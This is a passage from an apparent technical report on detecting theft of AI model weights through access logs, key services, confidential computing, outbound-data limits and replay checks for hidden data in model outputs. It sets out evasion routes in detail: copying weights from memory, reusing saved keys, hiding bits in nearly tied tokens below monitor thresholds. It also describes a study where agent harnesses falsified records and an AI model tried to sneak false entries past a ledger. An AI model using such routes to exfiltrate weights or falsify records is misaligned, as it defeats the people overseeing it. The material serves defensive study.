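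At the end of the week in the running example, there were ten legitimate copies of the weights. Under the new design, the original, the two replicas and the backup are encrypted. The other six, on the five servers and the test team's machine, are readable in memory while the model runs. The log would have six records for the week instead of seven, because the backup program can copy the encrypted file without a key.

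Whether a thief's additional copy leaves an entry depends on how the thief made it:

| What the thief does | New entry in the log |
|---|---|
| Takes the backup tape and gets the key from the key service | Yes, before the service releases the key |
| Takes the tape but never gets a key | No, but the copy is unreadable |
| Copies the weights from the memory of the server in d2 | No |
| Takes the tape and uses a key that someone saved after an earlier release | No |
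| Takes the tape and steals the key from the service's hardware | No |
| Copies a training checkpoint that nobody encrypted | No |

In the first case, the thief needs an authorised account to get the key, so the log gives investigators a name to start with. This improves on the original access log, which had no entry for a restored backup.

The saved key is a new danger because a thief who already has the tape needs only the key to decrypt it. Limits on how much data the servers send out slow the theft of a weight file, but they don't stop the theft of a 32-byte key, which a thief could write on a piece of paper.

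The developer can reduce this danger by encrypting each stored copy with a different key, so that the key released to the server in d2 does not open the backup. Li, Li and colleagues do something similar in *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* by giving every encrypted message a serial number that determines its key. The recipient learns the number only when the message arrives, and so has to make a new, logged request for each message. However, changing the keys after a theft does not protect the stolen tape, because the old key still opens it.

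### Moving the boundary into the chip

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a server is using them. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, and the processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the server's operating system never receives. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a version that extends this protection from an Intel processor to eight NVIDIA accelerators. It also encrypts the connections between the processor and the accelerators, and among the accelerators.

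The key service can use this by also checking, in step 5, that the server's hardware has attested to the software it is running and that the public key in the request comes from inside the protected environment. Only the software in that environment can then decrypt the reply. *Amulet* (2025), a design for running models on users' own devices, follows the same order. The device downloads the encrypted weights, passes attestation, and then decrypts the weights inside its protected environment.

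With this check in place, an administrator who copied the main memory of the server in d2 would get only encrypted data. But the software inside the environment can read the weights, and could write them to an ordinary file if it were programmed to. The key service therefore needs a list of acceptable programs, and somebody has to inspect them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a design for services that pass requests on to AI models, uses a transparency log for this. A client accepts a program only if the operator has signed its source code, the log contains it, and rebuilding the source gives exactly the program that the hardware attested.

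Sources disagree about how well the accelerator's own memory is protected. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted there too, and that the system keeps out even people with physical access. But they assumed this security and tested only its effect on speed. *CloakLM* (2026) treats weights in accelerator memory as exposed to attack even under confidential computing. Common software stores them in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which helps an attacker reconstruct the model. *CloakLM* breaks up and shuffles the blocks as an additional defence.

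In 2025 researchers published attacks that used equipment connected to a server's memory to break some of the protections of confidential computing, including attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attackers with that kind of physical access.

The guarantee that every key release is logged would still hold if an attacker used a false attestation. The attacker's machine would pass as an approved one, the request would go into the log, and the key service would release the key, giving the attacker the weights. The log entry would look the same as one for any other server loading the model.

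### Delay

The extra steps take little time compared with loading a large model. In tests by Li and colleagues, a decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds with 300,000 entries in the log. Collecting witness signatures can take less than a second, as in Valsorda's key directory. The wait is longer when the log publishes tree heads less often. *SafetyPin* updates its log about every ten minutes, so a user waits several minutes on average, but the phone can download the encrypted backup in the meantime. A server could also fetch the encrypted weights while it waits.

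Confidential computing slows the model itself. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced the speed of answering requests by about 1% to 3% with suitable settings and by 30% to 40% with unsuitable ones. The larger slowdown occurred mostly because the processor sent the accelerators many small instructions, each of which had to cross an encrypted channel. Training on eight accelerators was 10% to 13% slower, which would add at least nine days to a 90-day run. The tests did not include the time for attestation or for starting the protected environment.

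### Outages

A new server cannot load the weights if the log, the witnesses or the key service is unavailable. If each of the three works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, new servers will be unable to start for a total of about 26 hours a year. Geambasu and colleagues accept a similar loss of access in Keypad, arguing that people with highly sensitive files would rather lose access for a while than risk an unrecorded disclosure. A company whose customers are waiting for a crashed model to restart may not accept that tradeoff.

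Using several key services reduces the risk. Larch lets a user register with *n* log servers and choose a number *t* that must take part in each login. To be sure of seeing every login afterwards, the user needs records from *n* − *t* + 1 servers, because any group of that size includes at least one that took part in each login. A developer could similarly split the key to encrypted weights among five services so that any three can release it together. If each service works 99% of the time and they fail independently, at least three will be available for all but about five minutes a year. A thief would also have to corrupt three of them to get the key without an entry.

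A spare key is a simpler backup. Larch users can register a second hardware key with websites that support FIDO2, in case the log server goes down, but Dauterman and colleagues point out that anyone who gets hold of this key can log in without leaving a record. When there is no connection, Keypad can instead use a paired phone, which stores recently used keys, records each request from the laptop, and uploads the records later. If a thief takes both the laptop and the phone, the owner has to assume that more files are exposed.

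### Who keeps the key

*CryptoTensors* (2025), a file format for encrypted weights, assumes that a trustworthy key service exists and does not cover how to protect it. An access log depends mostly on this assumption. If the developer runs the key service alone, its staff may be able to change the software or extract the key, so an outside auditor would be relying on the company under audit.

Published designs spread this trust in several ways. Cheval and colleagues suggest that reputable organisations, such as charities and foundations, could each hold a share of the key. Ryan proposes that an international group of companies jointly manufacture the hardware. *SafetyPin* divides each backup key among 40 hardware modules out of a fleet of about 3,100, and stays secure even if an attacker controls one module in 16. It needs 50 to 100 times as many modules as the systems now in use, but they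 can be cheap, and its prototype used devices that cost $20 each. A developer with a few models and a few hundred loads a day would need far fewer modules.

Li and colleagues include safeguards in case the hardware fails. Their protected environment holds only part of each key and the recipient holds the rest, so an attacker who breaks into the environment cannot decrypt anything using only what is stored there. Inspectors also pose as ordinary users and request keys. If they receive a key that has no log entry, they know something has gone wrong. A service that cheated only for one particular customer could still pass these tests.

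A developer who lost the key would lose the model, so most developers would want a recovery copy outside the service. Anyone who obtained that copy could open every file encrypted with the key without leaving an entry in the log. The developer can divide the copy among several people in different places and seal each part so that opening it visibly breaks the seal.

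## Comparing the log with independent records

To find out whether someone has used a recovery key to decrypt the weights, an auditor has to look for traces in an independent record, one written by a party or device that the log's submitter does not control.

### Matching in both directions

Suppose a separate team operates the storage gateway in the running example and keeps its own list of reads. The auditor compares the two records in both directions, as a financial auditor does with a ledger and its source documents. A read on the gateway's list with no log entry was omitted from the log. If a log entry has no match on the gateway's list, the submitter may have invented it.

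Checking for invented entries can help detect theft, even though a thief wants fewer entries, because a submitter could disguise the theft by recording it as a routine backup on another machine. The total would then be right, but the log would omit the real read and include a backup that isn't on the gateway's list. Zhao recommends comparing in both directions because this tests completeness and occurrence together.

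The two records will rarely look alike. A server might fetch a 500-gigabyte file in 64-megabyte pieces, so the gateway would record about 7,800 requests for a single log entry. The two clocks may also disagree by a few seconds. The auditor needs rules for what counts as a match, such as the same machine, the same file and a start time within ten seconds. An auditor who writes these rules after seeing the records can easily explain away a real discrepancy. Each entry should also match only one read. Otherwise, if a thief copies the file from an authorised server just after a legitimate load, the auditor could match both reads to the same entry and miss the theft.

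### The Hearsay study

Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on AI agents that write software. An agent runs inside a harness, a program that passes messages between the model and its tools and records what happened. The harness therefore has the same role as the submitter of an access log.

A study of 16 agent frameworks found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it. The other thirteen keep no such log. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code and citing the relevant lines. A model from a second company also passed none of the frameworks, and its judgements differed only on whether one deserved partial credit.

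The 28 falsified records whose hash chains all verified came from aider, a coding tool. The researchers made aider leave out the model's reply in 14 of them and add a sentence the model had never written in the other 14.

#### Careful readers missed the changes

Reading a record closely is not a reliable way to tell whether it is false. In one study, researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and gave AI models the changed and original versions without saying which was which. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but suspected 42% of the originals. Human volunteers, voting in groups of three, identified 37% and suspected 10% of the originals.

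Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether aider's records were faithful, it rejected all 14 records that contained an invented sentence. It rejected only seven of the 14 that were missing a reply, but also five of the 13 faithful ones, so its answers were of little use for finding omissions.

#### The second record

The researchers then kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to the ledger. In the strictest test, the harness's only network connection went through the recorder, so it could not contact the model any other way.

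A program compared each record with the ledger in both directions and found all 28 falsehoods in aider's records. Further tests used records with a single altered item:

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records flagged as containing inventions or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Second AI model, five record formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after the researchers added exemptions |
| Third AI model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
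| Two more harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

A harness legitimately adds some text, so the program needs exemptions to avoid flagging it. In the first row, the program flagged 37 clean records when it used only the exemptions named in advance. The other exemptions reduced that to one, but the researchers wrote some of them after reading the records, which makes the result less convincing. For the third model, they fixed every rule before the first run.

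A program that flags nothing may have rules that are too loose. To rule this out, the researchers used the program to compare 199 clean records with the ledger from a different run, and it flagged every record.

The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, which had gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a popular harness, rejects a reply if the model calls several tools at once, and then records neither the reply nor the rejection. Of the 365 unaltered records in the whole study, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

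#### What the ledger could not record

One of the two missed alterations changed the last tool output of a run. Tool output normally enters the ledger when the harness sends it back to the model, but the harness doesn't send back the last output, so the ledger had only the program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. The comparison also skips the prompts that the harness writes, because no other party has a record of them.

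A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in its own record, so that the ledger contains it too. The researchers tried this by changing the output of failed tests to make them look successful. The messages in the ledger then matched the false record, but the exit codes revealed the failures in all 11 runs where a test had failed. This was possible because the ledger recorded what programs did as well as what the harness reported.

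An AI model that knew all the rules then tried to add false items without detection. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. When each ledger item was allowed to match only once, the attacker failed in all 50 attempts, but the stricter rule also flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness.

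Whoever runs the ledger could falsify it. In this study, the model's supplier had its own copies of all 708 calls in the third set of runs, and these matched the ledger exactly. An auditor could make the same check wherever the supplier keeps such copies.

The study covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, but its results are strong evidence that an outside record can expose omissions that neither a hash chain nor a careful reader detects. These results depend on the ledger's position. The researchers knew where to put the recorder because a harness must contact the model to do its job, but no single recorder covers every place from which someone could copy weights.

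### Independent records of access to weights

A developer already has several records that an auditor could compare with the access log. Each covers different routes:

| Independent record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Storage gateway's log | A read that the submitter left out | Copies from the disks beneath, from backups or from server memory |
| Key service's log | A key release with no entry in the access log | Later use of a saved key |
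| Job scheduler's list of servers running the model | A server that has the weights but no logged load | Copies that nobody runs on those servers |
| Inventory and scans of the company's machines | A copy that no entry explains | Copies outside the company |
| Network counters | A large transfer that no entry explains | Drives that someone carries out, and data hidden in normal traffic |

These records are useful only if they are independent in practice. If the submitter builds the access log from the gateway's list, the two will agree even when the gateway has missed reads. An administrator who can edit both could remove the same read from each. The key service's log gives more protection if another organisation runs the service. The EU's code also calls for a registry of devices, which an auditor could compare with scans of the machines.

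A network counter measures how much data passes through a connection, but not what the data are. If the weight file is 500 gigabytes, the seven reads in the access log account for 3.5 terabytes leaving the storage system. A counter reading of 4 terabytes suggests an eighth read that is missing from the log.

This works well only on a connection that carries little else. If the same storage system also sends out 40 terabytes of other files a week, and the company can account for that traffic only to within 2%, the uncertainty is 800 gigabytes, which is enough to hide the eighth copy. Interrupted transfers also add to the total, because the server has to fetch some of the data again. The counter on the storage system would show nothing unusual if the thief copied the weights from the memory of the server in d2. To detect that, the developer needs a counter where data leave the data centre.

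### Limits on outgoing data

A counter that measures the data leaving a data centre helps only if somebody checks it in time, whereas a limit on that data restricts a thief even if nobody is watching. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody has sent out more than 10 gigabytes of anything, however they broke in. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model over the network would take at least 100 days.

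Ryan Greenblatt proposed such limits in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He thought there was about a 60% chance that compressing a model's answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defence, even without strong guarantees.

Customers need the answers, so the limit can't be lower than the amount of data they receive. Rinberg estimates in *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, so a limit at that level would delay the theft of a 1-terabyte model by only a day.

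Compressing the answers before they leave would allow a lower limit. A compression program can use a language model's predictions of the next word to store likely words in very few bits. In tests on real conversations with chatbots, a general model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and models adapted to particular topics reduced it to 9%. If OpenAI's text compressed equally well, the limit could fall to about 90 gigabytes a day, and the theft would take 11 days.

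A commenter on the post objected that somebody would notice a thief using all the outgoing capacity, because every customer request would fail. A thief who wanted to stay hidden could use only the spare capacity a service keeps for busy periods. If that were 20% of a 1-terabyte limit, the theft would take five days instead of one. A thief who didn't care about being noticed could still use all of the capacity, and the limit would then determine how long the developer has to respond.

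Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose enforcing the limit in hardware. Their preliminary draft is for developers who want to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels. It puts the weights in isolated enclaves and restricts the flow of data out of each one, so the limit holds even if nobody detects the attempt. The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave, and requires other controls where they are not. To save capacity, a developer could remove a model's hidden reasoning from its answers, or move programs that need a lot of its output into the enclave.

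Transfers above the limit would have to use encrypted physical media. Network counters would not measure them, so the developer would need a separate record of each drive that enters or leaves.

Limits of this kind are in use, though few details are public. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that the company had in place by May 2025. Its systems can block traffic when unusual network use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to finish before being detected. It also found that, to set up the controls, it had to work out which data normally leave its systems. An auditor would need the same information to judge whether a transfer was unexplained.

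### Replaying a model's answers

A counter can't detect a thief who hides pieces of the weights in a model's normal answers, because the total matches what customers received. To find the hidden data, the developer has to check whether the model would have given those answers.

A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one at random. The random choices come from a seed, a number that always produces the same sequence. A thief who controls the server can ignore the seed and pick other plausible tokens that encode hidden data.

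Rinberg and colleagues describe a check that works as follows:

1. The company logs every request and answer, along with the seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these at random. Nobody else can predict which ones.
3. It runs the same model over the request and the answer, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It compares these tokens with the ones in the answer.

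The check is faster than producing the answer because the model can process all the positions of a finished text together.

Honest servers don't match the replay perfectly either. Computers round numbers, and accelerators may add them in a different order each time, so the replay can choose a different token when two are almost tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured this on four models in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of honest tokens differed from the replay. Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one difference, so an alarm on every difference would constantly flag honest servers.

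Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each difference is to come from rounding, and flag the unlikely ones. They also calculate the most that a thief could hide in the tokens that pass. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the maximum was under 0.5% of the information in the answers, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. From this figure, they estimate that a theft that would otherwise take a day would take more than 200 days. They measured it on ordinary chat requests, though, and warn that a thief might find requests that let them hide more data.

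The method also assumes that an append-only log contains every answer that leaves the server, and that no answer can leave without a matching request. The replay would not cover an unlogged answer. The developer can enforce completeness here because one machine passes all answers to customers and can block any that are not in the log.

#### Adding up weak evidence

A patient thief might change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine the evidence from many answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain a difference that rounding would rarely cause, and calculate a cautious upper limit *q* for that rate. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

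```
1 + λ(A − q)
```

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 if not. The monitor sets λ from earlier answers only, and raises it when these differences have been more common than expected. If *q* is 10%, λ can be at most 5. A suspicious answer then multiplies the evidence by up to 5.5, while a normal one can at worst halve it.

The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 200. If the server is honest and *q* is high enough, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that they set *q* too low, so the probability of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. This limit holds only while the requests and equipment stay similar to those used for the first measurement. The full method averages seven such tests, for differences of varying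 severity.

The researchers simulated two kinds of thief. One doesn't know the seed, and so can't tell which changes would look like rounding. The other knows the seed and changes only tokens that were nearly tied. The table gives the share of simulated thefts that the monitor detected within 250 answers, at each rate of hidden bits per token:

| Model | Seed unknown | Seed known, low rate | Seed known, middle rate | Seed known, high rate |
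|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1045 bits: 100% | 0.0069 bits: 0% | 0.0182 bits: 45.9% | 0.0357 bits: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.1587 bits: 100% | 0.0096 bits: 0% | 0.0238 bits: 0% | 0.0464 bits: 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.1831 bits: 100% | 0.0103 bits: 5.6% | 0.0258 bits: 100% | 0.0474 bits: 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.1203 bits: 100% | 0.0068 bits: 0% | 0.0165 bits: 0% | 0.0304 bits: 0% |

The monitor caught every thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. When the thief knew the seed, the result depended on the model: the monitor always caught the thief at 0.0258 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but never at the higher rate of 0.0304 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Honest servers running OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B produced more large differences, which made the thief harder to detect. Four models are too few to establish why.

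For comparison, the researchers used Rinberg and colleagues' classification to raise an alarm at the first token rated dangerous. This method missed every thief who did not know the seed and raised false alarms on 98% to 100% of honest streams. Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended this use and had not specified how to combine the results for individual tokens.

The simulated thefts also depended on an accomplice seeing the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. Some of the largest companies no longer give customers these probabilities, which would defeat the code used in the tests. However, a thief could use a slower code that works from the text alone.

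#### How long a theft would take

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 0.0258 bits per token, hiding it would take

```
8 × 10¹² / 0.0258 ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁴ tokens
```

or 310 trillion. A commenter on Rinberg's post estimated that all of Google's services together produced about 100 trillion output tokens a month in July 2025. A thief would have needed three months of that output, with hidden data in every answer. Volumes have grown since then, so the same theft would now take less time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could compress weights 16-fold or more with little loss, so limits and token counts based on the full file size overstate the protection.

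On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected this rate after a median of 85 answers. At the average length in the test, those answers contained about 38,000 tokens and could have carried about 1,000 hidden bits. That is a negligible part of a model, but a thief could hide a whole 256-bit decryption key in about 22 answers, well before the monitor would typically raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slow leaks of small secrets remain possible.

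### Why stolen weights are not missing

Nuclear plants have a more direct way to detect theft. The operator measures the uranium or plutonium on site at regular intervals, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the balance:

```
missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock
```

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15 should have 105 left. If it has only 97, then 8 kilograms are missing, roughly the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency considers enough for a bomb. The comparison can reveal a theft that nobody recorded, because taking plutonium reduces the amount left in the plant. Measurement error can hide a small theft, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

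In the running example, the developer had ten legitimate copies of the weights at the end of the week. If somebody makes another copy and takes it home, the developer still has ten. An inspector could visit all of the developer's machines, confirm that each copy is intact and still get a balance of zero. Counting copies reveals the theft only if the count includes the place where the thief keeps the stolen copy.

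Some objects that hold weights can go missing, though, so a developer can count backup tapes, drives and hardware security devices much as a plant counts fuel rods. A count would expose somebody who kept a tape, but not somebody who copied it and put it back. Measuring the data that leave through a connection is also a little like weighing plutonium, because a thief can't send 500 gigabytes without changing the total. But the developer has to explain that total from other records, which is far less precise than weighing metal.

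### Estimating what both records missed

Comparing two incomplete records can sometimes reveal how many events are missing from both. Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch more and see what share of the second catch has marks. For an access log, the log and an independent record take the place of the two catches.

Suppose an access log has 190 entries for a quarter, a separate monitor has 120, and 114 events appear in both. The log contains 114 of the monitor's 120 events, or 95%. If it also contains 95% of all events, the 190 entries imply a total of 200:

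```
total ≈ (190 × 120) / 114 = 200
```

| | In the monitor's record | Not in the monitor's record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 114 | 76 | 190 |
| Not in the log | 6 | about 4 | about 10 |
| Total | 120 | about 80 | about 200 |

Together the two records contain 196 different events, so an estimated four appear in neither. If the monitor is accurate, the log certainly omitted the six events that only the monitor recorded, and an investigator can examine each of them.

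Matching errors affect the estimate considerably. If five of the shared events fail to match because the clocks were wrong, the number of events found in both records falls to 109. The estimated total then rises to 209, and the estimated number of events in neither record doubles to about eight.

The calculation also assumes that the two records miss events independently. If a power failure stops both recorders while 20 more reads occur, the true total is 220. But the three counts are still 190, 120 and 114, so the estimate is still 200.

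A thief who deliberately avoids both recorders has the same effect. Whether the thief makes one secret copy or fifty, the counts don't change, and the estimate stays at four missing events, the number of reads that two imperfect recorders would be expected to miss by accident. In the running example, a thief copies the weights from a server's memory, and the access log and the gateway both list the same seven reads of the file. The formula gives a total of 7 × 7 / 7 = 7, so no events are estimated to be missing. The result is the same whenever two records match completely, even if both leave the same routes unwatched.

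The estimate can still help a developer judge how reliable the recorders are in normal use. For example, a log that misses 5% of ordinary reads needs repair even if nobody is stealing weights.

### What agreement supports

Suppose the access log and the gateway's record match in both directions for three months, under rules the auditor fixed beforehand. A read through the gateway could be missing from the log only if the gateway also missed it or somebody removed it from both. If different organisations run the log and the gateway, and the gateway has recorded all of the auditor's unannounced test reads, the match is good evidence that the submitter did not leave out reads on that route, and much better evidence than the log alone could provide.

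A third record of the same route makes it less likely that every record missed the same event, but it gives no evidence about events that took other routes. An auditor with limited time may learn more from one record of restored backups than from a third record of the gateway.

When a network counter agrees with a hardware limit, an auditor can put an upper bound on how much data left through that connection. If the limit is 10 gigabytes a day and the counter never exceeded it, at most 300 gigabytes left in 30 days. The auditor doesn't need to know how many people read the weights or whether anyone logged the reads. The bound covers whatever a thief sent through that connection, but not what somebody carried out on a drive.
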